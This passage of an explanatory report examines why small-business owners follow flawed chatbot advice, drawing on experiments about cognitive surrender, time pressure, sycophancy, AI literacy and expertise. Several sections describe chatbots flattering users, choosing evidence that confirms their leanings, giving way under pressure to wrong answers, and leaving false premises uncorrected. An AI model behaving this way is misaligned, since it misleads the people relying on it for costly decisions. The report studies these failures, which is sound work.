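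Comparing chatbots would not have revealed the problem, since all four left out the same thing. Gamage blames the way companies train their models, because the licensing rules are public and in English. The exercise cannot confirm this, because the models might have known the rule but assumed the question was about Europe. In that case, asking what India requires before export could have been enough, but a firm that didn't suspect an Indian requirement might not think to ask.

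The Saturn test found a similar omission in an answer about which debts to pay first. A free model recommended starting with the debts that had the highest interest rates, which usually costs the least overall. It did not mention that in the United Kingdom, missing rent or council tax payments can have far more serious consequences than carrying an expensive credit card balance. A shop owner behind on both her rent and her card could lose her premises if she followed this advice to save a little interest.

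A chatbot may also leave a mistake in the question uncorrected. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT gave investment advice without pointing this out. Similarly, if an owner asks for a plan to meet a tax deadline but gives a date a month too late, the chatbot could produce an otherwise sensible schedule based on the wrong date.

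### Which errors have become rarer since 2023?

Out-of-date information has probably become less common since the Kenyan and Nigerian interviews in 2023, because many chatbots now search the web. But they may still fail to find or use the latest rule. Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews still quoted capital gains tax rates that stopped applying in October 2024.

Models have also become more accurate on facts. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and quoted by Computer Weekly, notes improvement since the previous year's edition but adds that "even leading models continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates". None of the tests described above put the same business questions to models from 2023 and 2026, so how much rarer the errors have become for small firms is unknown. Fewer than a third of tax returns were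 correct in a 2025 test and 43% of money answers were accurate in a 2026 test, but the higher score may reflect easier questions as much as better models.

Better recall does little to improve a chatbot's advice when that advice depends on facts that exist only inside the firm. Suppose a caterer has $1,500 in the bank and gets an order worth $3,000. The ingredients cost $2,000, and the customer will pay after 60 days. A chatbot given only the price and the cost will correctly calculate a profit of $1,000 and may recommend accepting the order, even though the caterer cannot afford the ingredients. If she includes her bank balance and the payment terms, the chatbot can suggest asking for a $500 deposit, which would be enough if she has no other bills to pay in the meantime.

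The Kenyan adviser usually went straight to suggestions. A system that asked about cash first would avoid some of these errors, but if the owner has to guess what her ingredients cost, the system will calculate a precise answer from that guess.

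## Why do owners fail to notice wrong advice?

An owner could catch many of these errors by looking up a rule, redoing a sum or checking her sales book. Experiments suggest several reasons people often don't do this. Wrong answers read like right ones, failures may be too rare to keep anyone alert, and the advice often matches what the person already thought. People may also be in a hurry, or know too little to spot a mistake. None of the experiments tested owners of small firms. One tested managers, and most of the others tested volunteers at a university laboratory or on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

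### Wrong answers that read like right ones

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments in which people answered seven short questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Anyone who can add can check this in a few seconds, so such questions test whether people check an answer when it is easy to do so.

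In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone in a university laboratory. The other 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

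People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so their overall score was about 51%, slightly better than working alone. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65%. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

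The figure of 79.8% overstates how much harm the chatbot did, because its wrong answers were the ones that many people would have given anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of those questions. If the chatbot had no effect when they left it closed, the loss on questions where they consulted it was

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

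Participants followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they read, but they would have got only about 27 of those 80 questions right alone. The chatbot therefore caused roughly a third of the errors and, in the rest, confirmed people in mistakes they would have made anyway.

Shaw and Nave think that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so examine them less. This is plausible, but every answer in their experiment was confident, so it did not test whether people catch more errors in hesitant ones. The term "surrender" also implies that people did not examine the answer, but it includes participants who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, as well as those who copied the answer without reading it.

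When a chatbot tells a shop owner how much notice to give an employee, a wrong number of weeks would be worded as clearly as the right one, so she cannot tell from the wording whether the answer needs checking.

### When errors are rare

People may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. This may be why students in Skitka's flight simulation overlooked events that their aid missed. But every aid was equally reliable, so the experiment could not show whether a less reliable one would have kept them more alert.

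Shaw and Nave's results show that people can miss even frequent errors. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, and participants still followed most of its wrong answers. However, in the first two experiments nobody told participants which answers were wrong, so they may not have known how often the chatbot was wrong.

Checking less as errors become rarer can be sensible. A check is worth making when

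chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose that checking an answer takes an owner ten minutes, which she values at $1, and always reveals any mistake. If a mistake in a bread order costs $30 and one answer in ten is wrong, checking saves her $3 per answer on average, so it is worth the time. If only one answer in 50 is wrong, it saves her 60 cents, so she would do better not to check. But if the mistake would bring a $400 tax penalty, checking saves her $8 per answer even at one error in 50. She may get used to not checking advice about bread orders and then treat advice about tax the same way.

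An owner has to guess how often the chatbot is wrong, and the errors she misses make it seem more accurate than it is. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong and she notices only five of them, the chatbot appears to be right 95% of the time. A run of good answers is also weak evidence of accuracy. A chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, if its errors are independent. The students in Skitka's study, however, underestimated how accurate their automated aid was, perhaps because Skitka had warned them that it could fail.

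### When the owner is in a hurry

An owner with customers waiting may have only half a minute to read an answer. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of 485 participants 30 seconds per question and the others as long as they wanted. Participants could use a chatbot on every question except one, placed at random. On that question, 32.6% of those with a time limit answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of those without one.

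The time limit did not clearly make people defer more. People with a time limit opened the chat on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for people without one, and followed wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% against 74.6%). But they were less able to find the right answer themselves. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, people under time pressure who had consulted a wrong answer rejected it and answered correctly only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without time pressure. In another 13.8% of cases, they rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. The pooled analysis suggests that time pressure increased surrender, but the estimate is very imprecise, ranging from almost no increase to a nearly tenfold increase in the odds.

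Good advice was especially useful under time pressure. Participants who used the chatbot on at least two questions got 71.3% right within the 30-second limit when its answers were correct, much better than people did alone with unlimited time. When its answers were wrong, they got 12.1% right. An owner who asks questions during the busiest hour of the day may gain a lot from a reliable chatbot, but she would have little chance of recovering from a bad answer. The comparison is rough because participants had to read the question, type to the chatbot and enter an answer within the limit, and missed deadlines counted as wrong answers. Most owners could return to a difficult question after closing time.

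### When the chatbot agrees with the owner

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. An owner who writes "I'm thinking of cutting my prices, what do you think?" has told the chatbot which answer she is leaning towards. Even if everything it tells her is true, it may pick the facts that support her plan.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why this could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. When a person weighs two explanations, new evidence should change the odds as follows:

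new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the first explanation / chance under the second)

Suppose an owner thinks she is losing customers because of either her prices or her opening hours, and considers the two equally likely. She mentions prices, and the chatbot gives her three pieces of evidence, each of which she believes is twice as likely to turn up if prices are the cause as if opening hours are. Her odds that prices are the cause rise from even to 8 to 1, so she is now 89% sure. But if the chatbot would have found three such pieces of evidence whatever the real cause, she should still be only 50% sure.

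To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 Prolific participants to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another set from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. If a participant guessed that the numbers went up by two, 8-10-12 would fit both the guess and the rule, while 2-8-14 would fit only the rule and so show that the guess was wrong.

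| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In both groups, few people found the rule, and confidence rose on average. Flattery alone does not seem to explain this, and the choice of examples probably mattered more. Among participants whose chatbot was told to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share in the group whose chatbot had no such instructions.

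The game was abstract, and participants earned a flat $1.10 whether or not they found the rule. The comparison of confidence is also less reliable because 16.1% of those who saw random examples left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result, from decisions closer to those a business makes. Its 1,510 Prolific participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, most of which paid a bonus. In one task, they decided how many goods to produce without knowing the demand. In others, they worked out a tax bill from simplified tax schedules or forecast a company's earnings. They first said which way they leaned, then decided either alone or after chatting for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The default opening message to the chatbot included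 which way they leaned.

On average, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, shrinking the gap between their choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. On tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the chat to push people further apart.

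When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, 77.3% of its arguments supported that leaning, and the gap between the two sides stayed about the same as without a chatbot. So agreement influenced people, but with the ordinary chatbot the useful information had a larger effect. The share of supporting arguments also predicted people's choices better than flattery did, which fits the result of the number game.

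The chatbot could contribute more in the decision tasks than in the number game. In the number game, participants could learn only from the examples it chose, so one-sided examples left them with little other evidence. In the decision tasks, it could explain how to calculate a tax bill or point out a consideration that people had missed. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's agreement should do less harm when an owner asks how a tax works than when she asks why her customers have left, because the chatbot has no independent information about her customers.

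An owner may also talk a chatbot out of correct advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly push for wrong answers to a standard set of factual questions. Under this pressure, GPT-5.4-mini was 59.6% accurate with no special instructions and 81.9% accurate when instructed to put accuracy before agreement. They then had 398 Prolific participants discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. Participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. The quality of their final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

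Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did not want extra agreement either, and found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Both results could hold if people are comfortable with the amount of agreement they are used to. An owner's satisfaction with a chatbot would then be a poor guide to its accuracy, because people liked the chatbot less when it held to correct answers under pressure.

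### Nothing to test the answer against

Advice can look wrong only to someone who has some idea of the right answer. Suppose an owner can estimate her tax bill to within about $200, and a chatbot's figure is $1,000 too low. The error is five times as large as her usual one, so she would probably be suspicious. If her estimates are typically off by $800, the same error is barely larger than her usual one and would not stand out.

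Knowledge can help people notice wrong advice, and the clearest example is the radiologists who read mammograms with a faulty AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the less experienced. Experience was not randomly assigned, though, so other differences between the radiologists may have contributed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot also influenced participants more on tasks they had misunderstood at first (0.36 standard deviations, against 0.19 on other tasks). That difference could be due to chance, and being influenced more was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often useful.

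Business experience does not help much with a question that nobody can answer reliably, such as where a share price will be in a month. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a Harvard Business Review experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. Each looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chip maker, and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast with other managers or to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Afterward, everyone forecast again.

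The managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, and the discussion group's more accurate. Managers who used ChatGPT also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. But a manager could have copied a figure such as $142.35 from ChatGPT without being more confident.

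Although many managers took part, the accuracy result depends on one company's share price in one month. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. The change in forecasts is stronger evidence because it does not depend on what the price did later. But the experiment compared using ChatGPT with talking to colleagues, and had no group of managers who reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it does not show how much of the $7.31 difference came from ChatGPT and how much from cautious colleagues.

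The researchers suggest that ChatGPT projected Nvidia's past rise into the future and that its detailed answers impressed the managers. Research on stock forecasts supports the first explanation. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM forecasts extend recent trends too far and are too optimistic. In a 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4 forecast an average return of 2.2% for the following month across 9,959 cases, which would compound to about 30% a year. An owner who gives a chatbot three good months of sales and asks for a forecast may get a similarly optimistic answer, although these studies did not test sales figures.

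The managers might have been overconfident even without ChatGPT. The 2024 version cites earlier surveys in which executives gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return, but the actual return fell within it only 36% of the time. GPT-4's ranges were better calibrated than the executives'. The colleagues perhaps offered a reason for doubt, which an owner who works alone has to get elsewhere.

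### Would owners be more careful with their own money?

Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to testing this. Of 450 Prolific participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately after each question whether they had answered correctly. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
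|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With the bonus and feedback, participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% without them. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

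The people given money and feedback also did much better when working alone, so part of their improvement came from trying harder on every question. With wrong advice available, they scored 19 percentage points lower than alone, while the other group scored 12 points lower. The difference between 19 and 12 could be due to chance, because each person answered only one question alone. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that money and feedback made wrong advice harmless.

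Participants got the bonus and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. An owner may stand to lose hundreds of dollars instead of 20 cents, which might make her much more careful than a volunteer, but she seldom finds out within seconds whether an answer was wrong.

The other experiments also only partly resemble an owner's situation. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks are the most relevant to a shop because they included stock and tax decisions with money at stake, but they supplied figures that an owner would have to find herself. The managers who forecast Nvidia's share price had business experience, but they were not deciding how to spend their own money.

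### The till does not show the mistake

For many business decisions, the only feedback an owner gets is her revenue, which also varies for many other reasons. Suppose a shop takes in $1,000 in an average month, with a standard deviation of $300. In about two-thirds of months, it takes in between $700 and $1,300. The owner then follows bad advice that lowers her average monthly revenue by 10%, to $900.

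She compares the months before the change with the months after it. If the months are independent, the number she needs on each side is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 / 0.1)² ≈ 141

The factor of 2 appears because both averages are uncertain. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of 10%. The last term measures the normal variation relative to the loss. She would need nearly 12 years of records from before the advice and as many from after it.

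Few owners would wait that long, and a shorter comparison can easily mislead them. If revenue follows a bell curve, there is a 41% chance that she takes more in the month after following the bad advice than in the month before, and she would then conclude that it had worked. The chance that her average monthly revenue rises is still 34% when she compares three months on each side, and 21% when she compares a full year.

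If revenue varied by only 15%, she would need about 35 months on each side. With 12 months on each side and the original variation of 30%, she could reliably detect only a loss of about 34%. These figures assume that months are independent, but a slow month often follows another, so she would usually need even more months. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes some seasonal variation, but not the effects of a new competitor or a general rise in prices. Otis and colleagues could detect a loss of about 8% among weaker Kenyan firms because they compared hundreds of firms over the same weeks. An owner has only one firm and cannot see how it would have done without the advice.

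Owners can notice some mistakes more easily than others. If a baker orders too many loaves on a chatbot's advice, she can count the unsold ones at the end of the day. But if she orders too few, she sells out by noon, which looks like a success, and she may never learn how many customers left without bread. A forecast that is consistently too low could therefore go uncorrected for much longer than one that is too high. Pricing errors are even harder to notice, because a discount can bring in more cash while reducing profit.

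Tax mistakes can be easier to notice. If an owner files late because a chatbot gave her the wrong date, she learns from a penalty notice that she missed the deadline and what it cost her, and she doesn't need 141 months of records to interpret it. But the notice may come months later, and if she files every quarter, she could repeat the error several times before it arrives. The tax office will also contact her only about mistakes that it detects and has a reason to pursue, so if she pays too much because the chatbot left out a deduction, she may never find out.

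## Does limited digital literacy make people defer more?

Experiments do not support a simple rule that people with few digital skills are the most likely to follow a chatbot's wrong advice. Knowing the subject seems to protect people more than schooling does, though not completely. People who know a little about AI may defer to it more than people who know nothing about it.

The question is hard to answer partly because several kinds of knowledge get called literacy. A tailor may have the digital literacy to run her whole shop from her phone but lack the AI literacy to realise that a chatbot can invent a tax rule. She may also have left school at 12 and still know better than any chatbot how much cloth a school uniform needs.

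People who know less have good reason to defer more, because the less accurate their own estimates are, the more weight they should give to advice. A study that finds newcomers deferring more therefore shows automation bias only if it also finds that they follow more wrong advice, or that they defer more than the difference in accuracy justifies.

### Is a little knowledge of AI worse than none?

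In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall in between. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. None of these is a poor country, and the Russian and Chinese samples covered only city residents.

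Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's familiarity with AI (whether they had heard or read about it), experience (whether they had programmed or used AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions, which only 25 people got fully right). The table shows the estimated share of rounds in which people changed their answer after AI advice.

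| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These shares understate how much the advice influenced people. The advice was right in a random half of the rounds, so it contradicted people's first answers about half the time, however accurate those answers were. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, a switching rate of 25% means they switched in about half of those cases.

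The rise from the lowest scores is better supported than the fall at the highest. In the researchers' statistical model, the combined score affects the log odds of switching by

1.289 × score − 1.547 × score²

which is greatest when the score is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so for most of them the model predicts more switching as AI background increases. The 16% appears to be a prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score in the data, 0.86, the same formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The plain averages peak earlier, at a score of around 0.22, and then decline, which fits the researchers' theory better.

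The switching rate also includes both good and bad changes. AI background seems to have helped people who did poorly in the practice rounds choose when to switch. About half of their switches corrected a mistake at the lowest level of AI background, compared with nearly 70% at the highest. AI literacy may therefore help people use advice better without making them follow it less often.

### Cadets who followed less wrong advice

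In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, so the two groups had similar schooling. The cadets scored much higher on AI background, averaging 0.41 against 0.25.

In the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the estimated over-reliance rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background. This rate counts only rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. As a share of all the easier rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%.

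AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for whether participants were cadets or members of the public. Something else about the cadets may have protected them, such as their military training or West Point's selection process. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, although practice scores did not predict errors either. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets' error rate is based on only 20 errors.

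The cadets were keen on AI, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. This distinction did not help the cadets in the game, because both kinds of adviser were right half the time, but an owner could benefit from a similar habit of trusting a chatbot less on subjects where it has done badly.

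Kahn and colleagues also report that each group rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds. That would suggest a lot of under-reliance, but the figure is doubtful. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, yet they include 1,592 rounds for the public. The 702 people had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine, so the expected total is 1,560 even without that restriction. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which people were right from the start, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. The same problem would make the rates for wrong advice too low, especially for the public, who probably had more wrong first answers for the advice to agree with.

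The workers in Kenya and Nigeria who described checking AI output carefully were frequent AI users, but most also knew their subject and had clients who might complain. Those could be the reasons they checked, so their accounts do not show that AI literacy helps either.

### AI-trained doctors in Pakistan

Doctors have far more schooling than most small-business owners, and those in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had also completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* lists the Lahore University of Management Sciences as its lead sponsor.

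Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

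| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The loss on the three cases with errors was probably about twice the difference in the table, because the scores average all six cases. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, a 14-point difference overall means a loss of about 28 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger still.

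In the trial, schooling, medical knowledge and AI training together did not prevent over-reliance, even in people who were free to ignore the AI. They may still have reduced it, but every participant was an AI-trained doctor, so we can't tell how untrained doctors or people with less schooling would have handled the same errors. The doctors may have deferred for reasons other than laziness, since they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and the advice came from a system that is often right about such cases.

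A doctor in Lahore also has years of training in the subject and reference works, among other resources that a market trader lacks. If such a doctor can miss an error in a diagnosis, traders are unlikely to catch errors in tax advice reliably. But a trader may be much better at spotting bad advice about her own customers, so how far the result applies to small firms depends on what she asks about.

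### Does schooling change how people use AI?

In the nine-country survey, people with more schooling changed their answers slightly more often after advice from AI. Each step up the education scale went with an increase of about 0.7 percentage points, or 3.5 points from the bottom of the scale to the top, after adjustment for practice scores, age and other differences. This small effect goes against the idea that people with less schooling defer more. However, the measure included switches after both right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the better-educated participants followed more wrong advice.

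Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to business in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, which recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The less-educated group had a high school diploma and had completed at most half of a further qualification, while the better-educated group had completed more than half of one. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to find the cause in a short report with a table and a graph, then write a reply explaining it and proposing a solution. Randomly chosen participants could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, and good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards.

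Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. The assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less-educated group and 0.834 in the better-educated group, so the gap shrank to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. Less-educated people with AI scored about 0.69 standard deviations higher than better-educated people without it.

Deferring to the assistant seldom hurt participants in this experiment. The researchers had given the assistant the same report that participants were reading, which contained everything needed for a good answer, and they did not plant errors. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even when they put in little time and effort. The experiment therefore measures how much people gain from help that is mostly good, not whether they would reject bad help.

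Straight afterwards, the researchers tested what participants had retained by asking them to explain the cause of the problem and answer two questions about the report without AI. Less-educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so handing over part of the work had not left them worse informed. But they scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than better-educated people who had used AI. Scores were clearly higher only among people who had combined heavy use of AI with sustained effort of their own. An owner who asks a chatbot why her sales fell might likewise learn from the answer if she works through it.

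In the logs, better-educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised the work somewhat better. This might matter more in a real shop, where nobody has loaded the right report into the assistant and the owner has to decide what to tell it.

The Argentine result doesn't necessarily contradict the Kenyan one, in which the adviser seemed to widen the gap between weaker and stronger owners, because the studies compared different groups and set different tasks. Cruces and colleagues compared people by education, while the Kenyan researchers compared owners by earlier revenue and profit, and nine in ten of those owners had been to college. The Argentine participants only had to write a good answer, while the Kenyan owners had to act on one. AI could help a less-educated owner write a much better business plan, and the owner could still lose money by following it.

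### Knowing the trade

The clearest evidence that knowledge helps people reject wrong advice comes from medicine. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a page from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among the public, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, although they deferred more if they saw its answer before forming their own.

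Medical students, who had studied the subject but had little practice, followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors did. This is a reason to distinguish schooling from knowledge of the trade. A woman who has sold tomatoes for 20 years may have had little schooling, but she can compare a chatbot's demand forecast with her own experience, which a business graduate in her first month at the market can't do. The graduate might be better at judging advice about payroll tax, or neither might know enough to judge it.

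Results from 27 radiologists who read mammograms with a faulty AI assistant suggest that this kind of knowledge can be hard to detect until the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports them by level of experience.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
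| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the advice was good, but by almost 26 points when it was bad. Similarly, an inexperienced shop owner could follow a chatbot's good advice for months and get results like an experienced owner's, and neither would learn whether she could catch a mistake. The radiologists also had reason to trust the system, because the researchers made its first ten suggestions correct before including 12 wrong ones among the next 40.

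The aircraft experiment, part of the nine-country survey, offers weaker support from outside medicine. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Participants had seen their practice scores, so the high scorers may have switched less because they felt confident, not because they recognised bad advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice, practice scores made no detectable difference.

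### Typing, reading and language

None of these experiments isolated digital literacy in the ordinary sense of being able to use devices and find information online. The Argentine study excluded people without access to a personal computer, which ruled out a larger share of the less-educated group. Digital skills could plausibly increase or reduce reliance.

An owner who can't use a chatbot comfortably may not use it enough to over-rely on it. *BizChat* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2025) draws on workshops in Pittsburgh and interviews with 15 entrepreneurs to describe the skills that a seemingly simple chatbot requires. These include managing passwords, converting files, using a web browser and editing text. Some owners type with two fingers. Owners also help each other, for example by sharing a single ChatGPT account to save money and see how others phrase their questions. An owner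 who reads another's chat might catch a wrong answer or might follow it too.

The same lack of skill makes an answer harder to check. To look up a rule, the owner has to open another page, recognise the official source, find the right passage and compare it with what the chatbot wrote. If she finds each of these steps difficult, checking takes her more effort, so she will sensibly check less often, even if she is just as suspicious as a more skilled owner.

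BizChat, the researchers' own tool for writing business plans, is meant to lower these barriers. It accepts dictation at every stage, writes a first draft from the owner's website and lets her apply a suggested change with one click. In an invented example, a coffee roaster compares a suggestion with a sample plan on a government website before applying it, but an owner in a hurry could skip that check. The tool also prepares questions for her to ask a human expert, who might spot a mistake. Romero Lauro and colleagues had not yet tested the tool with owners when they described it, so it is unclear whether easier use leads to better decisions or only to quicker acceptance.

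Voice has a similar drawback. A trader who struggles to type can ask a question aloud, but if the answer is also spoken, she can't reread it or compare it side by side with a receipt. A written transcript helps only if she can read it easily.

The effect of language is hard to separate from the quality of the model. The earlier study across languages calculated overreliance risk by multiplying the rate of confident errors by the rate of reliance, so two languages can have the same risk for different reasons. Suppose a model gives confident wrong answers to 5% of questions in one language, and its speakers rely on 80% of confident answers. In another language, the model is confidently wrong 10% of the time and speakers rely on 40% of confident answers. The risk is 4% in both languages, even though speakers of the first are twice as likely to rely on a confident answer.

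People who read in a second language might also miss the words that express doubt. A trader who asks about a licence in English may notice the fee but miss the "usually" before it. But when the South African AI coach's questions seemed foreign or hard to follow, owners mostly engaged with them less, so language difficulty does not always make people defer.

### When there is nobody else to ask

An owner with no accountant, lawyer or experienced colleague may be right to follow a chatbot she knows is imperfect. Suppose she has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about regulations and would get half right by guessing. If she always follows a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, she gets 80 right. She also accepts all 20 of its wrong answers, so her over-reliance rate is 100%, but she makes 30 fewer mistakes than she would alone. This is not automation bias, because the chatbot's greater accuracy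 justifies the weight she gives it.

Another trial in Pakistan found a large benefit from using an LLM. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained in AI worked on up to six written cases. Those who could consult an LLM scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The LLM alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it, so on average they would have scored higher if they had followed it more closely.

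Doctors in the trial with planted errors averaged 73.3%, even though half of the recommendations they received were wrong, while doctors without an LLM in the other trial scored 42.6%. The cases may have been easier in the trial with planted errors, where doctors with good advice scored 84.9%, so this comparison doesn't show that badly flawed advice is better than none. Written cases also give the AI nearly all the facts, which an owner's short question about her shop rarely does.

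The argument depends on the advice being good enough. If the changes in accuracy from the skin study apply, members of the public break even when

share of advice that is right × 13 = share that is wrong × 21

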